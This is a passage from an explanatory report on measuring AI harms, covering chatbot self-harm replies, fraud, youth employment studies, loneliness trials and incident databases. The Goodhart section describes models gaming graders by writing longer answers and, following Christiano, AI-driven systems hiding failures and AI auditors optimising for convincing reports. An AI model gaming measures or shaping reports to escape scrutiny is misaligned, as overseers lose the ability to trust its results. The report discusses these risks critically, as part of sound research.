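- Each person at risk has exactly one such conversation a week.
- Explicit signs of planning or intent, which is what OpenAI counted, are the same as seeking support, which is what the question asks about.
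- A reply that falls short of OpenAI's standards is one that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.
- People use the default model, and models before GPT-4o, for which there are no figures, did as badly as GPT-4o.
- Other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time.
- Chatbots fail in ordinary conversations as often as they do in OpenAI's tests.

The estimate of users also looks too high. It reaches 243 million Americans a week by December 2025, while only about 249 million American adults use the internet. Some of the excess may come from people who use two chatbots and are counted twice.

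Most of these errors would not change the conclusion. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and the 0.15%. If twice as many users were at risk in both years as estimated, harm and exposure would both double and harm per exposure would stay the same. Reversing the trend in exposure would take a much bigger error, because the share of users at risk would need to have fallen by two thirds in a year.

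The share of undesired replies is the one factor that does not cancel out, and the assumption about it could change the verdict. The figures come from tests that OpenAI built from conversations in which its models were especially likely to fail, and the company says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A lower failure rate in ordinary use would not affect the result if it fell in the same proportion, but a smaller proportional fall would. When clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the calculation assumes a fall of 87%, from 60% to 8%. If the clinicians' figure applied from August 2025 onwards, harm per exposure would fall only to about 0.7 of its earlier level, and the simulation would put more than half of its weight on "unclassifiable". Much the same would happen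 if ChatGPT improved as assumed but its competitors did not improve at all.

Some evidence from real use suggests that ChatGPT improved. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards in conversations about self-harm became 65% less common after it introduced new safeguards, so "mitigating" is the best guess for ChatGPT, at least for late 2025. The evidence is much weaker for chatbots in general, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. If each large company took a random sample of its real conversations every month and published the share of bad replies, analysts could drop the weakest assumption.

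Annual totals also hide changes within the year, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Under their assumptions, bad conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the monthly number peaked at around 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 126,000 by December, close to its level in January 2024.

Incident databases added little here. The method uses them as a lower bound, because the true harm cannot be smaller than the recorded harm. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two cases in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025, but almost all of the increase came from two reports about chatbots in general. The outcome that matters is how many people hurt themselves because of a bad reply, and even a perfect count of bad replies would not measure that.

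### Why deliberate attacks are harder to measure

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify two of their cases of intentional harm. One was criminals using AI in cyberattacks on large financial organisations. The telecoms company Verizon collects records of data breaches from investigators, insurers and police. In its data, breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About two thirds of the sector's breach records lack the victim's size, so the fall among large organisations may be noise.

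Exposure was a bigger problem. In the second year, about 96% of the recorded incidents at large organisations were successful breaches. The figure is probably this high because organisations deal with failed attacks without reporting them to Verizon, rather than because criminals succeed that often. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attackers now use it.

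The other case was investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI). Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though many victims may not have known that scammers were using it. Most victims also never complain, and older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims go to a government body or consumer organisation. To measure exposure, the researchers needed the number of attempted scams. Security companies report steep increases, but they measure different things, such as attempts on call centres or fake faces used to pass identity checks. The number of American adults online is well known and almost constant, but it measures how many people scammers could reach, not how many scams they attempted.

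Car companies record the miles their cars drive, but criminals keep no public record of the people they failed to deceive, so an analyst can count scam victims but has no number of attempts to divide by. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempted scams are growing faster than successful ones, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they rightly don't present this as a finding. Surveys could help by asking a random sample of people how many scam approaches they had received and whether they lost money. Governments may already have better data on cyberattacks, since financial organisations have to disclose breaches to them.

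### When the number becomes a target

People being measured gain a reason to tamper with the result once budgets or reputations depend on it. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, formulated what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His examples, as *Campbell's Law* recounts, include police forces that officials judge by the share of crimes they solve. Officers then fail to record complaints, or wait to record them until they have solved the case. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for lighter sentences. These practices raise the share of crimes recorded as solved without making the public safer.

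The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, only one of which involves cheating.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error. Every imperfect measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also favors scores that the noise has raised. Suppose that half of the variation in chatbots' safety scores is real and half is chance. We should then expect a chatbot that scores 20 points above average to be only 10 points safer than average. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to overcome, because one can estimate the noise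 and discount high scores to account for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that underreports wind speed in winds stronger than it was built for. In the self-harm case, mentioning crisis lines more often may make a chatbot safer up to a point, but a chatbot that answers every sad remark with a crisis line number may drive away people who would otherwise have kept talking.

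In *causal* Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise every pupil's marks without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, an automated grader may learn to reward length, and a model trained to maximize the grader's score will write longer answers that are no better.

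In *adversarial* Goodhart, the variant closest to Campbell's police officers, other people act on the measure to reach their own goals. Harm per exposure is vulnerable to this because a company can change the denominator. Suppose its detector finds 1,000 conversations about self-harm, of which 100 go badly, a rate of 10%. The company then makes the detector more sensitive, and it picks up another 1,000, mostly milder, conversations, of which 10 go badly. The rate drops to 5.5% although the chatbot has not changed. The company could also do this in good faith, because, as OpenAI points out, finding a useful share of rare, dangerous conversations means accepting some false positives.

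The damage from optimizing a measure depends partly on the kind of error in it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes the true goal worse. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large, with the strong form more likely if such gaps are common enough. A safety score that is usually slightly wrong is therefore less dangerous as a target than one that is nearly always right but occasionally misses a disaster.

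*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extends the worry to society as a whole. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and quickly. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick result to learn from. Christiano draws the same contrast between lowering reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. Institutions already favour the goals that are easier to measure, and machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

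At first, people notice the problems and improve the measures. Eventually, Christiano argues, the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they leave the repairs to machines that are also pursuing something measurable. The police might then keep complaints low by hiding their failures and intimidating those who complain. Laws might seem to work because people can no longer see the problems they were meant to solve. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because the system is good at appearing prosperous. If he is right, the indicators will look best when they are least useful, which is the most troubling part of the argument for anyone who monitors society.

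One reason for doubt is that people usually notice absurd answers. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to work out the ideal diet, it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar, and he did not follow it. But that mistake was obvious, and the computer only gave advice. People have less chance to object when a system acts by itself and makes subtle mistakes. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, expected that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to reverse such damage, and that a society which could no longer do so would soon lose control. Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that people would solve the underlying technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His forecast has a plausible mechanism, and the drift from outcomes to measures that it starts from is old and well documented, but the later stages, in which nobody can correct that drift,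 remain conjecture.

### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to use several indicators, which reduces the effect of random error. If a regulator averages four independent safety scores of the kind described above, a chatbot that comes out 20 points ahead will be about 16 points safer, instead of the 10 expected from a single score. Using several indicators also helps reveal when a gain in one place does not carry over to another, as Demirer and colleagues found by measuring commits, releases and use of the finished apps. But averaging does not remove an error that all the scores share. Four indicators that rely on the same company's detector will all improve when the company adjusts it. Manheim and Garrabrant also expect similar dynamics whether one measure is used or several, so a determined company may learn to game all four.

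Audits, in which an outsider checks a sample of cases, are better at catching manipulation, provided that the sample can include cases that were never recorded or flagged. An auditor who reviews the files of Campbell's police officers would miss the complaints they never recorded. A survey asking the public about crimes they have suffered would find them, just as surveys of fraud victims revealed how few complain. An auditor of chatbots should likewise sample at random from all conversations, including those the company's detector did not flag, although finding a rare problem this way takes a very large sample. Auditors may also disagree with each other. Clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the replies they judged for OpenAI, so a small improvement could easily come from a change of clinicians. Christiano's argument suggests that if AI systems do the auditing in future, and people choose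 the ones whose reports they find most convincing, the audit will become another measure to optimise.

The last remedy is to avoid using some measures as targets. OpenAI's testing shows why this is needed. The company uses the same written guides to desirable behaviour to train its models and to score them. On its automated test for self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. This is good evidence that the training works but weaker evidence of safety, because any mistake in the guides affects both the training and the score. The clinicians' comparison provides a partial check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and some of its advisers also wrote model answers.

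A regulator monitors harm in order to act on it, so a measure with no consequences would be pointless. But a company that knows an indicator can trigger an investigation has a reason to influence it. If the regulator keeps the measure secret, the public cannot check it. A workable compromise is to publish the question and the definition of harm in advance but keep secret which conversations will be sampled until after the company has replied to its users. Clinicians whom the company does not pay could then rate that sample. If the company's published score kept improving while the rate of bad replies in the hidden sample stayed the same, the regulator would know to stop relying on the score.

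## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Even an indicator that nobody has manipulated can show that something changed without showing why. If young people find it harder to get office jobs after companies start using AI, the reason may be AI, higher interest rates, a correction after overhiring during the pandemic, or some mixture. To work out AI's share, researchers have to estimate the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without AI. Because it can't be observed, researchers use a stand-in, usually people or companies that AI has affected less. Most disputes over AI's effects are about whether the stand-in is a good one.

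### Finding a stand-in for a world without AI

The most common method is *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in a group that AI affects strongly with the change in a group that it affects less:

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

Suppose that after AI's arrival, young workers' employment falls from 100 to 90 in jobs where AI could do much of the work and rises from 100 to 103 in other jobs. The estimated effect of AI is (90 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −13 points.

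The calculation assumes that without AI both kinds of job would have followed parallel trends, so E would also have risen to 103. Suppose that technology companies cut back their hiring at the same time, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that this alone would have reduced E to 95. AI's true effect is then 90 − 95, or −5 points, and the other 8 points of the estimated fall come from the slump. The slump would cancel out if it hit both kinds of job equally, but it hits the exposed jobs harder, because software jobs are among those most exposed to AI and also depend heavily on technology companies.

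Researchers can look for such problems by checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. They can also use older workers as a second comparison. If older workers in exposed jobs fell 8 points behind older workers elsewhere, subtracting those 8 points from the 13 would leave the correct answer of 5. But the second comparison fails if slumps hit the young hardest, as they often do.

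AI may also affect the comparison group. If the three additional people in less exposed jobs had moved from exposed ones, total employment would have fallen by only 7, but the estimate would still be −13.

Another method uses *staggered adoption*, the fact that companies start using AI at different times. If junior hiring drops at each company soon after it adopts AI, whether in 2023 or 2025, a single shock such as a rise in interest rates does not explain the pattern well. The method assumes that, without AI, hiring at adopters would have changed as it did at companies that had not yet adopted. This assumption can fail, because a struggling company might buy AI tools and freeze hiring for the same reason, to save money. The comparison can also mislead if companies stop hiring before they adopt because they expect to need fewer people, or if a company that never adopts cuts staff after losing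 customers to one that did.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets access to AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In the Chinese hospital experiment, the few patients who used the chatbot were probably unusual, so the researchers compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not. Such a comparison is still reliable only if few people drop out for reasons connected with the treatment, and if one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The second condition rarely holds in a labour market, where a person who works faster with AI may take work from someone in the control group. Researchers also cannot give a random half of an economy access to AI and withhold it from the rest.

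### Measuring how exposed a job is

Employment studies need to sort jobs by how much AI could affect them. Economists call this a job's exposure to AI, a different meaning from the one in "harm per exposure", where exposure is a count of occasions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes how the most widely used scores work. The scores start from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so.

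Suppose the model could halve the time needed for four of a job's ten equally important tasks on its own, and for another four with additional software. The job's score would be (4 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.6. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score, which is lowest for construction and extraction, at 0.07, and highest for computer and mathematical occupations, at 0.74.

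These scores measure what AI could do, not whether people use it or whether the time it saves leads to fewer jobs. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may take on more clients. Some researchers therefore also use records of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do, which let them distinguish requests to do a whole task from requests for help with one.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025, is the best-known study of this kind. Its latest revision uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and occupations are sorted into five equal groups by their exposure to AI.

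Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

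The study's headline figure was 13% in the first version and 16% in the second, but these are not successive measurements of the same indicator. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since switched to a simpler comparison, which shows the shortfall growing from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Two further results suggest that AI played a part. Young workers' employment fell furthest behind in occupations where people ask Claude to do tasks for them, but the same pattern did not appear in occupations where people mostly ask it for help. The gap also arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. One would expect this if AI took over beginners' tasks while experienced staff remained useful, but a hiring freeze for any other reason would look much the same.

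Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap between the most and least exposed groups is 18 points, but it shrinks to 9 after they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, because the adjustment then removes a separate cause. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

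The sample also leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which was within the margin of error. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services. They disagreed most in education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights its survey.

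### Interest rates and earlier slumps

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline in jobs began too early for AI to be its main cause. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released and just as the US central bank began raising interest rates sharply. Almost half of the employment decline that the original study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for companies. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but others can check the dates using the same job advertisements.

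They also show how a hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Each older group loses people at the top of its age range but gains as many from below. This explains why young workers suffer most when hiring stops, but not why it stopped. A freeze caused by AI would have the same effect.

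Frank and colleagues reach a similar view from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. In a simple before-and-after model, exposure has a large effect after the release, but the effect disappears once the model lets exposed occupations react more strongly to interest rates. Insurance data are a weak test of the claim about young workers, because graduates who never found a first job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release.

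Interest rates may explain some of the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the 18-point gap barely changed, though they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from years before 2020 and may suit factories better than offices. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau used government records covering whole industries and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, which fits AI better than interest rates. But few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so if AI was responsible, employers must have been acting largely on what they expected it to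 do.

The pandemic also makes AI's effect harder to isolate. Jobs exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020 because people could do many of them from home, so some of their later decline was only a return to normal. In ADP's longer records, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 put the most exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed.

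Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to earlier downturns and measured how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind, after subtracting the changes for older workers and for other industries. The shortfall was about 16% in the recent period, 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Chatbots cannot have caused the two earlier shortfalls. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions and have not clearly done so this time. In household survey data, the size of the recent shortfall depended heavily on the method used, and it nearly vanished under one method.

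Payroll and government records clearly show that young people's prospects in exposed jobs have worsened, but much of the early decline probably had causes other than AI. Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the years since, because rates stopped rising and later fell while the gap kept widening, and there was no recession. AI is a plausible cause of part of that later widening, but none of these studies can reliably estimate its share. Another possible cause is that employers are keeping their staff and hiring few new people. A St. Louis Fed study, as reported by Higher Ed Dive, describes such a "low-hire, low-fire" economy and links about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. That link is a correlation, and demand for people who can work with AI is not the same as AI replacing people.

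### Companies that use AI and companies that do not

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the reduction should be larger at companies that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Using a chatbot had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

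This is strong evidence that chatbots had not quickly replaced Danish beginners, but the records stop in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. The comparison would also miss any harm that spread beyond the adopting workplaces. Meng and Chen report that other researchers have found slower junior hiring inside US firms that adopted AI, so the answer may depend on the country or on how researchers define adoption.

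Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found little effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Chandar, who also helped write the ADP study, in which a national survey showed no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations. But such a result is reassuring only if the study could have detected an effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) points out that American workers spent only 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026 and reported saving about 2% of their working time. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, employment would have fallen by only about 2%.

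They then asked whether the survey data exclude this worst case. On their scale, a value of 0.36 would mean that all the time saved had become lost employment. In one of the comparisons they re-estimated, the data are compatible with values up to 0.39, so the worst case remains possible. This result depends on several assumptions, including that time savings are proportional to exposure, but it shows why a policy paper should not report "no significant effect" as "no effect".

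### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI is much simpler, but it leaves out jobs lost without a layoff. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes a job only if a company announced the cut and named AI as the reason, so it misses positions that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Those are the main ways young workers lost ground in ADP's records. Goldman also used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

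Employers can also exaggerate AI's role in these statements. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for job cuts that were really caused by poor results or by overhiring during the pandemic. Investors may prefer to hear about new technology than about weak sales. The recruitment and outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. A monthly count can fall by 97% without a matching decline in AI's ability to replace people, because a few large announcements can dominate a month. Employers had also begun to cite market and economic conditions more often instead.

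"Because of AI" can also mean different things. A company may dismiss people because software now does their work, or because it wants to spend their salaries on computer chips. Both are effects of AI, but retraining staff to use the software would help only in the first case. AI and a recession can also combine to cause layoffs. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists found companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. In the next recession, many employers may truthfully blame the economy for the timing of cuts that AI made possible.

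### Chatbots and loneliness

Surveys that find heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people can't show that chatbot use causes loneliness, because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. A trial can separate the two explanations if it randomises how much people use chatbots.

In a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025, researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. Voice seemed better than text at first, but its advantage faded among heavy users.

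The most widely repeated finding was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this finding is only a correlation, as it would be in a survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare different ways of using ChatGPT but cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would have been without it.

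A better test would offer a chatbot to a random half of people who do not yet use one, or pay a random half of heavy users to cut down, and follow everyone for a year. A thousand participants would still be far too few to detect rare harms such as suicide. Detecting those requires population data, which brings the same difficulties as in the employment studies.

### Public debate and the missing baseline

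Any before-and-after comparison needs a measurement from before the change. Employment statistics go back decades, but there is no similar series for the quality of public debate. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2025, reports the results of a workshop on this problem with 16 investigators and researchers. It also reviews 86 papers on the harm that generative AI might do to the information people rely on. Just over a third of the papers raised the concern that generative AI would undermine democratic decisions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off laboratory experiments, such as asking people whether they could tell AI-generated content from human work.

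Researchers have no reliable baseline from before generative AI for influence operations, in which governments or other groups covertly try to sway opinion. They had documented many of these operations, but as separate case studies, chosen because someone happened to discover them, and they can't now go back and take a representative sample from 2021. If investigators find twice as many operations next year, the cause may be more operations or more investigators.

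Some questions need two baselines. To find out whether AI-written fake research is eroding trust in science, one would need to know how many unreliable papers journals rejected or retracted before AI, and how much people trusted science then. Databases record retractions, but individual journals hold the records of rejections. One would also have to detect which papers AI wrote, and Lai and colleagues consider the accuracy of existing detection methods contested.

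They found narrower questions more promising. Courts and hospitals keep records over many years and could note each use of AI, whereas too many things affect democracy for one study to cover. To study elections, researchers could ask voters where they looked up their polling place and whether they were sent to the right one, then count those who failed to vote because of AI's mistakes. Financial fraud also has a usable baseline, because the authorities recorded losses long before deepfakes. Where nobody has measured an outcome, researchers should start now. A survey of trust taken this year cannot show what effect chatbots have already had, but it will provide a baseline for measuring later changes.

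### Acting before attribution is complete

Attribution takes time partly because the records arrive late. The Danish study appeared in March 2026 but covered the effects of AI only up to the end of 2024. Detecting small effects also takes a lot of data. For one of the US comparisons, Meng and Chen calculate that the margin of error would have to shrink by between 51% and 64% to rule out the worst case. Since the margin usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly four to eight times as much data. But waiting also makes attribution harder, because fewer unaffected people and companies remain for comparison as AI spreads.

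Some decisions do not depend on whether AI is the cause. A 23-year-old who cannot find a first job needs help either way, so a government can subsidise apprenticeships before it knows whether AI or high interest rates are responsible. A tax on automation, however, would do little for young workers if high interest rates were the real problem. Advising students to avoid fields exposed to AI would be premature, because Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models affect had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations.

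Governments can also make future studies easier. Meng and Chen ask for employers' records of recruitment, replacement and departures, linked to AI use measured before each decision. Iscenko and Curto Millet would track employment, wages, job advertisements and changes in the tasks people do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already publishes a dashboard of employment by age and AI exposure, updated monthly.

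Attribution can be much faster when the suspected cause is a feature of one product than when researchers are studying AI's effect on the labour market. A developer can test whether a new version of its chatbot makes people more dependent by giving it to a random half of users and keeping the old version for the rest. With millions of users, a few weeks may be enough to detect even a small change in behaviour. A regulator could require such a trial before a company releases the new version to everyone.

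## Finding harms in news reports, social media and outside tests

Only a developer can run a randomised trial on its own users. Journalists, researchers and most regulators must rely on public evidence, mainly news reports, online complaints and chatbots' answers to outsiders' questions.

### From a news article to an incident

Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, where human editors check them and group those about the same event under one title. The database includes alleged harms and near misses, so an entry is not proof that harm occurred. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, 123 named people had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

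Incidents can also be entered years late. In September 2026 the database added a case from a 2022 news report, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife. In the same week, because a trial was about to start, it added the case of an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Counting incidents by date of entry would put both in 2026.

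The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, leaves nearly all of this work to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each group and discards the ones that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events.
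3. The models then classify each article from its own text, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country, using three articles from prominent outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

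The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article will probably become a separate incident. This is a serious weakness because lawsuits and trials often begin months after the harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's count is higher partly because its coverage is wider and partly because it counts some events several times.

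Many harms never reach either collection. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it, and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of all events passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking reply from an American chatbot, which passes easily, with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim of the model can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it.

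Journalists' interests also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some fluctuate, and others decline. A theme's share can fall because the problem is shrinking, editors have lost interest, or coverage of another theme has grown faster.

### How far the labels agree with human experts

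Researchers also use language models to classify incidents already in the databases. The MIT tracker's model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, according to its makers, who have not yet published the figures. The tool stores a short reason for each label so that people can investigate mistakes, and Mylius acknowledges that it still misclassifies some incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling how companies and authorities responded to incidents. Two people labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers, and the model agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

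Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model to decide which incidents matched two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving cars and one about chatbots. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement. Agreement between the model and the human raters averaged 0.69 for cars and 0.81 for chatbots, while agreement among the human raters averaged 0.56 and 0.68.

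The model did worse than these averages suggest at judging whether the harm in question had actually occurred in the car incidents. On that question, people agreed with one another at 0.80 but with the model at only 0.51. The test also used only three or four people per question and a single run of one small model. Still, all three checks suggest that language models sort incidents about as consistently as people do. That is good enough for finding relevant entries in a large database, but people often disagree with one another about these labels, and agreement about the entries can't make up for events missing from the database.

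### A count that rose from 2 to 10,014

Counting victims is harder than labelling entries, as Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database for bad chatbot replies about self-harm shows. A language model read each entry, decided whether it matched the question, and estimated the lowest and highest number of cases the entry described. A script then added up the estimates, giving totals of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

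The search found two matching entries in the database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, rather than ten thousand. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies, and three summarised a wider problem. Almost the entire total came from two of these summaries. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's figure does not count bad replies, since a user can show such signs and receive a good answer.

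The same search in the OECD's monitor, limited to American cases, found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four victims among them. An official who saw only the automatic results could have concluded that harm had risen tenfold or five-thousandfold, depending on the database.

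Simple precautions would have caught this. The script could separate single events from summaries of many, and a person could check any entry that supplies more than, say, a tenth of the total. The method also has a rule against reporting a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The search of the AI Incident Database found only two for 2024, so it should have reported no trend.

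### Checking news reports against mandatory ones

Researchers can rarely check how well news-based databases track real harm, because they seldom have a complete record to compare them with. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database.

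They aimed to place each type of harm in one of six phases, as health agencies did with COVID-19 when case counts were too unreliable for exact estimates. The table lists the phases and the rules for assigning a month to each. "Risk" is measured in standard deviations from the series' average, and "rising" refers to the trend over three months.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
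| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported an incident | No incidents that month |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic | Risk below −0.3, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Any level of risk, rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents stay frequent | Risk of 0.3 or more, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards contain them | Risk between −0.3 and 0.3, not rising |
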